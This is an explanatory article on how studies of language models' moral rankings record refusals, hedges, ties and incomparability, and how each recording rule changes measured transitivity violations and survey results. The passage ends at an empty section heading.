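# Refusals, Ties and Incomparability in Measuring the Moral Rankings of Language Models

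## What models say when they do not choose, and how researchers record it

People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help with decisions that have a moral side, in fields such as medicine, hiring and criminal justice. Researchers want to know which acts a model treats as more wrong than others. A common method is to show the model two wrongs, ask which is worse, repeat this for many pairs and build a ranking from the answers. Sometimes no ranking fits the answers, as when a model calls A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The method also depends on an answer for every pair, and models do not always give one.

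### Five replies to one question

A model asked "Which is worse, breaking a promise to a friend or reading a stranger's letters?" may reply that breaking the promise is worse. It may also decline to compare the two, or explain what is wrong with each and conclude that it depends on the promise and on the letters. Other possible replies are "they are equally bad" and "they cannot be compared".

A model that picks the broken promise states a *strict preference*, written A ≻ B. The term "preference" comes from economics and does not imply liking here. In a "which is worse?" task, A ≻ B means that A is worse. In a *refusal*, the model declines to compare the options. In a *hedge*, it discusses both options, or concludes that "it depends", without picking one. "They are equally bad" expresses *indifference*, or a tie, written A ~ B. "They cannot be compared" expresses *incomparability*, written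 A ∥ B, which means that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Every reply except the strict preference is a *non-choice*.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses that decline a request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards, ranging from a bare denial to a long explanation with alternatives. A model can also decline a moral comparison for other reasons, and "refusal" covers those cases too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, labels explicit and implicit non-compliance separately. It uses "hedge" for a softening phrase inside a non-compliant reply, rather than for a whole reply that ends in "it depends".

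*Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (Hamadi and Kaci, 2019), a paper on French university admissions, derives strict preference, indifference and incomparability from the single relation "at least as preferred as". The same definitions apply to moral verdicts if the relation is changed to "at least as bad as", written ≽. Each pair of items, A and B, then raises two yes-or-no questions, whether A ≽ B and whether B ≽ A.

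| Is A at least as bad as B? | Is B at least as bad as A? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A ≻ B |
| No | Yes | B ≻ A |
| Yes | Yes | A ~ B (tie) |
| No | No | A ∥ B (incomparable) |

A tie is therefore a complete judgment, and it affects how other pairs compare. If breaking the promise and reading the letters are equally bad, and taking credit for a colleague's work is worse than breaking the promise, then taking the credit is also worse than reading the letters. The table has no row for a refusal, because a model that refuses has answered neither question, which is different from answering no to both. It has no row for most hedges either.

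Incomparability is harder to place. Its row holds two definite answers, but a person who says "they cannot be compared" may mean only "I cannot tell". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts unranked pairs by whether and how the person could come to rank them. Some can be ranked in exactly one way once the person learns more or thinks longer. Others could be ranked in several ways, and nothing determines in advance which. Some can never be ranked, because the person cannot weigh the two options' advantages on a common scale. The entry's example is someone who cannot decide whether she would rather lose the Giza pyramids or the giant panda as a species. A model that replies "it depends on what the promise was about" may be able to choose once it is given that detail.

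In *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020) similarly distinguish between preferences that are incomplete because the options have incomparable features and those that are incomplete because the chooser lacks information. They relate their model to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness (the options are not ranked yet) and assertive incompleteness (they cannot be ranked).

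Philosophers disagree about whether the assertive kind exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the positions. Joseph Raz describes a person who must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and holds that neither is better and that they are not equally good; the argument turns on what happens when one option improves slightly. Some opponents reply that the careers do have a ranking and that people merely lack the knowledge to see it. John Broome and others put the difficulty down to vagueness. "At least as good as" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, so it can be neither true nor false that one career is better. Part of the appeal of this view is economy, since everyone already accepts that words are vague and nobody then needs a further relation between options. Ruth Chang adds a further relation anyway: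 Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" in creativity, which is a positive comparison and a different one from equality. (The encyclopedia calls all such pairs "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation at all. A ∥ B covers both.)

These disputes are older than language models, but a researcher takes a side in them, perhaps without noticing, when deciding what to do with a reply. If "they cannot be compared" means that information is missing, it makes sense to supply the information and ask again, but if it is the model's judgment about the options, replacing it with a choice or a tie discards the model's answer.

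### Rankings of three items

Let A be breaking the promise, B reading the letters, and C taking credit for a colleague's work. *Completeness* requires at least one "yes" for every pair, so it allows ties but excludes the last row of the table. *Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C.

A ranking that is both complete and transitive is a *weak order*. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) use these definitions for moral wrongness in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They point out that a weak order lets us give each item a number, so that one item is at least as wrong as another exactly when its number is at least as high. If C ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ~ B, the numbers could be 2 for C and 1 each for A and B.

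If A and B are incomparable instead of tied, the ranking becomes C ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ∥ B. It is still transitive but no longer complete, which makes it a *partial order*. (Hamadi and Kaci would call it a "partial preorder" if it also contained ties.) A researcher who gives every item a single score can't represent this ranking faithfully, because two scores are either equal or one is larger, so A and B must come out as tied or ranked. This scoring method therefore rules out incomparability before the researcher looks at any replies.

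*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether the choices of language models fit a scale of value, defines completeness in the usual way, with ties allowed, and calls undecided pairs "preferential gaps". It then uses a proxy for completeness: how decisively a model chooses, and whether it becomes less indifferent. The proxy fits the paper's own definition only loosely, because a tie already satisfies completeness, so a model that moves from ties to firm choices becomes more decisive without becoming more complete.

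They also state a weaker version of transitivity that covers only strict preferences: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. The judgments C ≻ A, A ~ B and B ~ C satisfy this version because no two strict preferences form a chain, but they violate the fuller version, under which A ~ B and B ~ C would make A and C equal. So the number of violations a researcher counts depends partly on which non-choices they record as ties.

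### Where non-choices come from

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and to avoid taking sides on contested questions. A moral dilemma can trigger either behavior. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) gave three older models dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, and it attributes the unanswered ones to guardrails of this kind. Such a refusal is evidence about when the model answers, but hardly about how it would rank the two options.

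A non-choice can also come from a weak or absent preference. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) observe in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical situations and may say they are picking at random.

An apparent refusal may be only a formatting error, in which the model answers the moral question but doesn't put the answer where the researcher's software looks for it. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports, as an anecdotal impression, that many apparent refusals in its dilemmas were errors of this kind. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case. Nearly all the flagged replies from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, engaged with the dilemma and declined only to place a moral question on a numeric scale, but the study's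 rule flagged them together with refusals. These replies could be read as format failures or as objections to the idea that moral wrongs can be expressed in numbers.

### Four ways to record a non-choice

*Coding* is the rule by which a researcher turns a reply into data. Suppose a researcher asks a model about the promise and the letters twenty times. Six replies pick the promise, two pick the letters and twelve are non-choices. (The numbers are invented.)

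The researcher can discard the twelve non-choices, which leaves eight replies, of which six, or 75%, call the promise worse. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* counts a reply as valid only if the model clearly selects one of the two options, and reports the share of valid replies as the *valid response rate*, which would be 40% in the invented case. Discarding assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the given ones, so that nine of the twelve would also have called the promise worse. This is plausible when the non-choices are formatting slips, but much less so when a model declines exactly the comparisons that are sensitive or close. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, refusals were concentrated in two veterinary dilemmas, and the researchers left both out of the main analysis. If all twenty replies are non-choices, the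 pair drops out of the data, and researchers cannot test the transitivity of any *triple*, or set of three items, that contains it.

Another rule records a tie. The researcher can enter A ~ B for the pair, or divide each non-choice equally between the options, so that the promise gets 6 + 6 = 12 of the twenty replies, or 60%. Chawla and colleagues build the same idea into a statistical model. Each item i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that the language model picks i over j is

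p = α/2 + (1 − α) · σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. With probability α the model flips a fair coin, and otherwise it chooses by the scores. (Their data consist of forced choices, so the coin flip is an assumption about how some of those choices arose. They do not recode individual refusals.)

Recording a response as a tie treats the two options as equal. This is accurate for "they are equally bad" but wrong for "they cannot be compared", and a bare refusal gives no evidence of equality. A recorded probability of one half is also ambiguous. Many researchers use *order averaging*, asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the two answers. A model that always picks the first option then scores exactly one half on every pair, although it never rated any pair as equal.

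A researcher can also force an answer. Mazeika and colleagues end their prompt with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". Wasson and colleagues ask for only a number, but they don't use a written reply. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the researchers can take the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. This discards every other answer, including the occasional "Both" or "Neither" from one model. Little was lost in their data, because the two numbers carried nearly all the probability. But the same calculation would turn probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 into a two-to-one preference, even if the remaining 0.97 were on words that begin a refusal. Researchers can also ask again until the model complies, which is slower.

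Forcing a model to choose assumes that it has a hidden preference, which the format reveals. Economics has long made a similar assumption. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains, revealed preference theory, which infers what people prefer from what they choose, assumes completeness, meaning that a person can rank any two options. According to *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021), without completeness an observer can infer from a choice only that the person did not strictly prefer the rejected option. A model that must answer and picks the promise has shown, at most, that it does not rank the letters as better. It may rank the promise as better, rank the two as equal, or have no ranking of them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that a fully rational subject can look less than rational when the format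 demands a preference between things that it cannot compare. The same paper objects that developers usually collect human preference data for training AI systems in this way, with no option to declare two answers incomparable.

Finally, the researcher can record non-choice as a separate response. The results for the pair are then 30% promise, 10% letters and 60% non-choice, ideally with refusals, hedges, ties and incomparability in separate columns. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" as well as picking an option, and use a second language model to sort the replies into four types. Keeping non-choices assumes the least about why the model did not choose, but it still assumes that the model's wording is meaningful and that the sorting is accurate, and either assumption may be wrong. Even with human subjects, *Eliciting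 and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) calls it a challenging task to tell strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness apart, and a model's "it depends" could come from any of the sources above.

A "Depends" answer also creates a practical problem, because standard ranking methods take wins and losses, and it is neither. Mahajan and colleagues recorded neutral answers separately but excluded them when computing rankings, reasoning that the resulting ties would make a dense ranking impossible.

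## How each recording rule changes the count of transitivity violations

The recording rule can determine whether a model looks transitive. For example, four wrongs, a, b, c and d, make six pairs. A model asked which wrong in each pair is worse might answer a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ d and a ≻ d, and decline to compare a with c or b with d. The four answers fit only one order, abcd, from worst to least bad.

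### Four counts from the same replies

Four items contain four triples, and each triple here includes exactly one declined pair.

| Triple | Answers given | Discard | Record a tie | Force: coin flip | Force: lean towards abcd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a ≻ b, b ≻ c | incomplete | mixed violation | cycle half the time | consistent |
| a, b, d | a ≻ b, a ≻ d | incomplete | consistent | consistent | consistent |
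| a, c, d | c ≻ d, a ≻ d | incomplete | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| b, c, d | b ≻ c, c ≻ d | incomplete | mixed violation | cycle half the time | consistent |
| **Violations** | | **no rate** | **2 of 4** | **1 of 4 on average** | **0 of 4** |

If the researcher discards the refusals, no triple has all three judgments, and the violation rate is zero divided by zero. (A careless script may print this as zero violations.)

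If the researcher records refusals as ties, the triple a, b, c becomes a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ~ c. The two strict judgments require a ≻ c, so this is a mixed violation, and b, c, d fails in the same way. The other two triples satisfy transitivity. In a, b, d, for instance, a ranks above both b and d, which is consistent with a tie between b and d. A refusal recorded as a tie therefore produces a violation when the other two judgments in the triple already imply a strict ranking of the refused pair.

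When a researcher forces an answer, the number of cycles depends on how the model chooses when it has no preference. If it picks either option with equal probability, the triple a, b, c becomes a cycle whenever it picks c over a, and the triple b, c, d becomes one whenever it picks d over b. On average, one of the four triples is a cycle, though a single run may give none or two. If the model consistently favours the order a, b, c, d, there are no cycles, but this tendency need not have a moral basis. A model that always picks the first option when undecided gives no cycles if asked "a or c?" and "b or d?", and two if asked "c or a?" and "d or b?".

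Research on human perception has a similar problem. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* points out that two standard models contradict each other. In the model of forced comparisons, observers can always tell which stimulus is greater, so they would never call two stimuli equal. In the model of same-or-different questions, observers cannot tell which stimulus is greater if the difference is small enough, so they would have to guess in a forced comparison.

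A researcher who keeps the refusals as a separate response can report four answers, two refusals and a range: whichever way the model might have decided the missing pairs, the number of cycles lies between zero and two. (Had the model said "they cannot be compared" and meant it, both chains would fail as they do with ties.)

Missing pairs can also hide a real inconsistency. Suppose the model had answered d ≻ a instead of a ≻ d. The answers would then form a loop, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a, and no ranking could fit them. When every pair has a strict answer, some three items in any loop also form a loop, so a count of triples detects the inconsistency. With two pairs missing, no triple is complete, so the count misses the loop. A researcher who discards replies should therefore search for loops of any length.

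### Discarding and the triples that remain

Most data sets have more than four items, and some triples still have answers for all three pairs. If the model answers each pair independently with probability r, a triple is complete with probability r³. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) notes this for comparisons sampled at random. An answer rate of 95% leaves 86% of triples complete, 80% leaves 51%, and 50% leaves 12.5%.

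The formula gives an average, and small sets can depart from it. In the four-item example the model answered two thirds of the pairs, so r³ is about 30%, or slightly more than one of the four triples. No triple remained, because the two refused pairs have no item in common and every triple contains one of them. If the model had instead declined a versus c and a versus d, the triple b, c, d would have remained. With seven items, the number Wasson and colleagues used, each pair belongs to five of the 35 triples, so three refusals can remove 15.

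Losing triples makes an estimate less precise but does not necessarily bias it. Pokharel and colleagues asked language models which of two people should get housing or emergency care first, and to save money they asked about only 40% of the pairs. That leaves about 6% of triples complete. In a simulation with 30 items, they varied the share of observed pairs from 20% to 100%. The average estimate of consistency stayed close to its full-data value, but its spread grew as more pairs were missing. The average stayed close because the researchers chose the pairs at random, so whether a pair was missing did not depend on how the model would have answered it.

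Discarding refused pairs can lower the measured rate of transitivity violations even if the model ranks no better. Suppose five of ten wrongs are about equally bad, and the other five are clearly separated from these and from each other. A model forced to choose picks at random between any two of the close five and ranks every other pair correctly. Cycles can then arise only in the ten triples drawn entirely from the close five. On average, a quarter of those will be cycles, which is 2.5 of all 120 triples, or about 2%. If the model instead refuses the ten close pairs and the researcher discards them, 60 complete triples remain and none can be a cycle, so the measured rate falls to zero. If the model had refused ten pairs at random, the expected rate would have stayed at 2%.

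Studies of language models as judges of other models' writing provide evidence that violations cluster in this way, though these judges choose the better of two texts rather than the worse of two acts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examined judgments of summaries written by eight systems for each of 30 documents. For every judge, the median document had no cycles, but between a third and a half of documents had at least one, and in the worst case 30% of a document's triples were cycles. The documents with cycles were typically those whose summaries differed only subtly in quality.

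The data in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) come close to a direct test of discarding. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare three closely matched chatbots on 805 instructions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. Its judgments were intransitive on 68 instructions, about 8%. On 217 instructions, all three preferences kept their direction when the order was swapped, and only one of the 68 violations was among these. A researcher who discarded every triple with an unstable comparison would therefore report a violation rate of about 0.5% instead of 8%. The model answered these unstable comparisons rather than refusing them, but if a model declined the comparisons it could not make reliably, discarding its refusals would lower its reported violation rate in the same way.

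Some refusals fall on pairs that are not close. For example, a safety rule may block any question that mentions sexual violence, including comparisons the model would have ranked easily. Discarding such pairs could raise the violation rate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Counting violations with and without ties

The standard way to count cycles dates from 1940, when the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed it as a check on human judges. It requires a strict answer for every pair. Let sᵢ be the number of items that item i beats. In a triple that is not a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, so item i heads sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 consistent triples. Subtracting these from the total gives the number of cycles among n items:

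T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

Suppose the model in the four-item example picks c over a and b over d when forced to choose. Then a, b and c each beat two items and d beats none, so T = 4 − 3 = 1.

Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistency* is ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest possible number of cycles. For n items, T_max is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. The coefficient equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Four items allow at most two cycles, so one cycle gives ζ = 0.5.

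A model that answers at random produces cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes of three coin flips are cycles. As the number of items grows, the largest possible share also falls towards a quarter, so in a large set no model can do noticeably worse than random answers. In such a set, a cycle rate of 5% is about a fifth of the maximum. A low count is also limited evidence that a ranking fits well. In simulations with graded comparisons, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that an adapted version of the Kendall and Babington Smith test had limited power to detect a bad fit, because it uses only triples.

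The formula doesn't work when ties are allowed, because a triple can then be inconsistent without being a cycle. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) extends the count to include ties. There are then seven types of triple, of which four are consistent. The other three are the cycle, the mixed violation and the intransitive indifference, in which A ~ B and B ~ C but A and C are not tied. Allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triples among four items from two to four, and the maximum share in large sets from 25% to 81.25%.

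Chance level rises as well. Three answers with three possible values each have 27 patterns. Thirteen of these are weak orders and fourteen are violations, so a model that picked "first", "second" or "tie" at random would violate transitivity in 52% of triples. (Xu and colleagues list the fourteen patterns, though two of the lines as printed have ≻ where the sense requires ~.)

Kułakowski's worst case for four items consists of a ≻ b, c ≻ d and four ties. Each of the four triples contains one strict judgment and two ties, which violates transitivity. Under the tie rule, a model could produce this record by answering two unrelated questions and refusing the other four. It would then have the highest possible violation rate, even though its two answers cannot contradict each other.

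Kułakowski replaces the old maximum in ζ with the new one. The tie-coded version of the running example has two violations out of a possible four, so it scores 0.5. With the old maximum of two, it would have scored 0, the lowest possible. The forced version with one cycle also scores 0.5, although it has half as many violations, so scores from formats with and without ties are not directly comparable. Kułakowski objects to breaking ties by telling a judge to toss a "mental coin", and argues for building ties into the model instead. This argument does not extend to refusals, because Kułakowski assumes that the judge has ranked or tied every pair.

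The tie rule can affect the count more than the choice of model does. Xu and colleagues used order averaging and treated any value between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They then recounted violations in the same data without this band, so that any value other than 0.5 counted as a preference.

| Judge | Violations with the tie band | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | 0.3–2.0% |
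| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 0.3–2.9% |

The ranges cover four groups of three chatbots. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose largely by position, so averaging the two orders left many of its values close to one half. The band turned these values into ties, which produced violations. Without the band, a small remaining lean decided each pair. Xu and colleagues suspect that this lean came from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which would rank the texts consistently for reasons unrelated to quality. If they are right, the four-item example's steady lean also occurs in real data, and the low violation rate without the band is not evidence of good judgment.

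Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, likewise trace most violations to ties. Their baseline method presents each pair to the judge in both orders and records a tie when the two verdicts differ. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, 20.3% of sets of four texts contained a violation. They then added up the judge's probabilities for "better", "worse" and "tie" over both orders and chose the verdict with the largest total. The violation rate fell to 3.8%, and exact agreement with verdicts that people had checked rose from 76% to 82%. The baseline had evidently recorded some ties where the judge had a correct preference. Moral rankings have no comparable set of checked verdicts, so a researcher who breaks ties this way cannot easily check whether a ranking with fewer violations is also more accurate.

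Their rates are also per set, not per triple. With sets of five texts, the same baseline gives 37%. The four-item example, coded with ties, would have a violation rate of 50% counted by triple and 100% counted by set.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead measures how far the answers are from a ranking, by counting the fewest judgments that would have to change to produce a weak order. This avoids counting the same faulty judgment in several triples, but the researcher's coding can still count against the model. In the tie-coded example, a single change, reversing b ≻ c, produces a weak order in which a and c are tied above b and d, which are also tied. Restoring the order abcd takes two changes, one for each tie. The smallest repair therefore overturns an answer the model gave and keeps the two ties the researcher supplied.

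### Refusals entered as one half

Many studies use probabilities rather than single verdicts. P(ab) is the probability that the model picks a over b, and P(ba) = 1 − P(ab). A researcher who splits refusals equally enters P(ab) = 1/2 for a pair that the model always refuses. The effect on the count of transitivity violations depends on the test.

The *single-order test* checks whether some strict order of all the items agrees with every pair at least half the time, so that P(xy) is at least 1/2 whenever x is above y. Wasson and colleagues call this the *weak utility model*. A value of exactly one half is allowed whichever item is placed higher, so it doesn't constrain the order. Entering one half therefore has the same effect on this test as leaving the pair out and still checking all the other pairs together. Either way, the test would detect the four-item loop that a count of complete triples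 misses.

The *mixture-of-orders test* starts from a different idea of inconsistency. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a method which draws a complete ranking at random, and then answers every pair from it, never produces a cycle within a run, however much its rankings differ from one run to the next. The test asks whether the probabilities could have come from such a process. There must be weights on the possible orders, adding up to one, such that P(xy) equals the total weight of the orders that place x above y. Wasson and colleagues call this the *general random utility model*. (Of their 60 sets of forced choices, 36 passed the single-order test and 13 the mixture test.)

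For three items the mixture test reduces to an inequality that must hold for every arrangement of x, y and z:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

This is because orders with x above y have total weight P(xy) and orders with y above z have total weight P(yz). The overlap between these two groups must have weight at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, and every order in it places x above z. The inequalities are sufficient for up to five items. With seven items, Wasson and colleagues had to check the probabilities against all 5,040 possible orders.

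Suppose a model always picks a over b and b over c but refuses a versus c, so that P(ab) = P(bc) = 1 and P(ac) = 1/2. The order abc fits every pair at the one-half threshold, so the data pass the single-order test. But 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.5, so no mixture fits. Every order in the mixture would have to place a above b and b above c, and therefore a above c, but P(ac) = 1/2 requires half of them to place c above a. Wasson and colleagues use these numbers to show that data can pass one test and fail the other. The four-item example fails the mixture test twice for this reason.

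If the model instead refuses a versus b and b versus c but always picks a over c, then P(ab) = P(bc) = 1/2 and P(ac) = 1. These replies pass both tests. The order abc fits, with P(ab) and P(bc) exactly at the threshold, and an equal mixture of the orders acb and bac reproduces all three probabilities. If the refusals were recorded as ties, the same replies would count as intransitive indifference.

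*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) applies the single-order test to every ordered triple, requiring P(xz) to be at least 1/2 whenever P(xy) and P(yz) both are. This requires a weak order in which x ranks at least as high as y exactly when P(xy) is at least 1/2. A probability of 1/2 therefore counts as a tie, and ties must be transitive.

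Both patterns above fail this version. When P(ab) = P(bc) = 1 and P(ac) = 1/2, the triple b, c, a fails. Since P(bc) is 1 and P(ca) is 1/2, P(ba) should be at least 1/2, but it is 0. When P(ab) = P(bc) = 1/2 and P(ac) = 1, the triple c, b, a fails in the same way.

| P(ab), P(bc), P(ac) | Does some order fit? | Does every ordered triple pass? | Does a mixture fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1/2 | yes | no | no |
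| 1/2, 1/2, 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 1/2, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | yes | yes | yes |

Wasson and colleagues define the weak utility model by whether an order exists, but they test it by checking every ordered triple. The two procedures can disagree only when a probability is exactly one half. This will rarely happen with probabilities read directly from a model, so the difference probably had little or no effect on their results. But a researcher who enters refusals as one half adds such probabilities to the data, and the result may then depend on which procedure the software uses.

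Refusals also have different effects under two versions of a stricter condition. Song and colleagues also require P(xz) to be at least 0.9 whenever P(xy) and P(yz) are. A model that refused every question would have a probability of 0.5 for every pair and would pass, because the condition would never apply. Wasson and colleagues add the requirement that every pair reach 0.9 in one direction, so a model that refused even one pair would fail.

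When researchers repeat each question, refusals often make up only part of the replies for a pair. Splitting them equally between the two options moves the probability towards one half but never past it, so it does not change whether an order exists. It can, however, change the result of the mixture test in either direction. Suppose a model picks a over b, b over c and c over a, each 80% of the time. Then P(ac) = 0.2, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and the model fails the test. If the model also refuses half of all the questions and the researcher splits the refusals, the probabilities become 0.65, 0.65 and 0.35. The sum falls to 0.95 and the model passes, although the cycle is still there. Refusals on a single pair can also make a passing model fail. A model with P(ab) = P(bc) = P(ac) = 0.9 has a sum of 0.9 and passes, but if it refuses 80% of the questions about a and c, splitting those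 refusals lowers P(ac) to 0.58 and raises the sum to 1.22.

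## Surveys that discard refusals or fill them in

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 28 language models to choose between two actions in moral scenarios, discarded some of the refusals and recorded others as one half. Their data set, MoralChoice, contains 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life, and 687 clear ones, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their refusal rates are out of date, but researchers still use similar rules for recording refusals.

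### Two rules in one average

For each ambiguous scenario, Scherrer and colleagues worded the question in three ways, each with the actions in both orders, and collected ten replies to each of the six versions. In early trials some commercial models refused a small set of scenarios, so they added an instruction not to decline. They excluded the remaining invalid replies and calculated the share of valid replies that chose each action. If a model gave no valid reply to a version, they entered 0.5 for that version. The model's score for the scenario is the average over all six versions.

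A refusal therefore has no effect on the score as long as the model answers that version at least once. If the model refuses all ten times, the version counts as an even split. Suppose a model always picks action 1 in five versions and refuses nine times out of ten in the sixth. The score is 1 if the remaining reply picks action 1, 5/6 (0.83) if it picks action 2, and 5.5/6 (0.92) if it is another refusal, so one reply out of sixty can change the score by 0.17.

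Entering refusals as one half also makes them look like indecision. Scherrer and colleagues measure how uncertain a model is within each version of a question and how consistent it is across versions. Together these measures can identify a model that always picks the first option, because it is certain within each version but changes its answer when the options are reordered. But they can't be used to distinguish a model that is evenly split from one that refuses everything, because both score one half on every version, which counts as maximal uncertainty and perfect consistency.

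This probably had little effect on the main finding, that most models were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios. Only five models refused relatively often, and two of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's text-bison-001, were among the few that showed a clear preference. The other three were small models, and small models commonly refused with a bare "I cannot". The added instruction included that phrase as an opening the model must not use. On the clear scenarios, the researchers noticed small models repeating the phrase before random text and did not count these replies as refusals. Some of the small models' refusals on the ambiguous scenarios may also have been repetitions of the instruction's wording.

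Researchers still tell models not to decline. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a study of whether models judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts, requires an answer of exactly "yes" or "no" and tells models "Do not refuse, abstain, or hedge." One of its prompts asks the model to give the strongest case for the opposite answer before it decides. The answer format has no way to record a tie if the model rates the two cases as equally strong.

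### One model, four valid response rates

Other surveys borrow their dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human decisions. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the participant decides which of two groups it will kill. For *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) generated 50,000 such scenarios and put them to several models, though GPT-4 received only 10,000. The study excluded every reply that did not clearly choose one of the two options. The valid response rate was almost 100% for PaLM 2, about 95% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 80% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Takemoto left out the 13-billion-parameter version, which answered almost nothing.

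Simple bounds show how much the excluded replies could matter. Suppose 60% of a model's valid replies spare the younger group. At a valid response rate of 95%, the share over all scenarios must lie between 57% and 62%, whatever the missing choices would have been. At 80%, it lies between 48% and 68%, so the model might spare the younger group less than half the time. At 6%, it lies between 4% and 98%, so the valid replies put almost no limit on the overall share.

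Valid response rates as low as 6% do occur. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* tested the smaller Llama 2 on the same kind of scenarios, with and without an assigned persona. The model gave valid responses 93% of the time without a persona, but only 11% when told to answer as a man, 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person.

In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) tested the same size of Llama 2 with the Moral Machine's own texts in ten languages and got no usable answers.

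| Survey | What the prompt asked of Llama 2 (7B) | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|
| Persona study | Choose a case, no persona | 93% |
| Takemoto | Choose the case that is better for autonomous driving | 80% |
| Persona study | Choose as a very religious person | 6% |
| Vida and colleagues | Choose as the self-driving car | 0% |

Vida and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Takemoto to the scenario texts, since Takemoto had written new descriptions. They did not test this explanation, and the instructions also differed. The gap between 80% and 93% is harder to explain, because the persona study followed Takemoto's method for generating scenarios and used the same settings for Llama 2. A valid response rate evidently depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a rate from one survey can't be assumed to hold in another.

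Personas affect models differently. GPT-3.5 gave valid replies 86% of the time without a persona, 79% as a non-religious person and 99.8% as a conservative. With the same conservative persona, Llama 2 gave almost no valid replies.

This complicates the persona study's conclusion that political personas shift the models' moral choices more than other personas do. Llama 2 answered about 720 of the 10,000 scenarios as a conservative and about 3,600 as a progressive. If it answered different kinds of dilemma in the two roles, its measured preferences could differ even if it would have made the same choice in both roles in every scenario. GPT-4o provides better evidence for the conclusion because its valid response rate was about 90% or higher with every persona, and its choices also shifted most between the two political ones.

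Vida and colleagues presented 13 dilemmas in a row, as the Moral Machine website does, and repeated the whole session if any reply failed. They dropped five of their twelve models because too few sessions succeeded. The three Llama 2 models refused, while two Falcon models did not follow the required format and answered, for example, in Chinese characters. Excluding all five treats refusals and format failures alike, although the Falcon models may have been willing to choose.

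Across the remaining models, 38% of Arabic sessions failed, compared with 1% of English ones. (The paper says these averages cover all models, but they evidently leave out those that failed everywhere.) Individual Arabic replies may have failed much less often. If replies fail independently, a failure rate of only 3.6% per reply makes 38% of 13-reply sessions fail. Similarly, a model with Takemoto's 80% valid response rate would complete about 5% of its sessions. Triples are lost in the same way, since one missing answer also removes two valid answers.

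The causes also varied by language. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro blocked many Arabic prompts as dangerous, while in Korean and Chinese the models often wrote local characters instead of "1" or "2". A difference between a model's Arabic and English preferences could therefore come partly from which questions the filter blocked.

### Refusals that follow the topic

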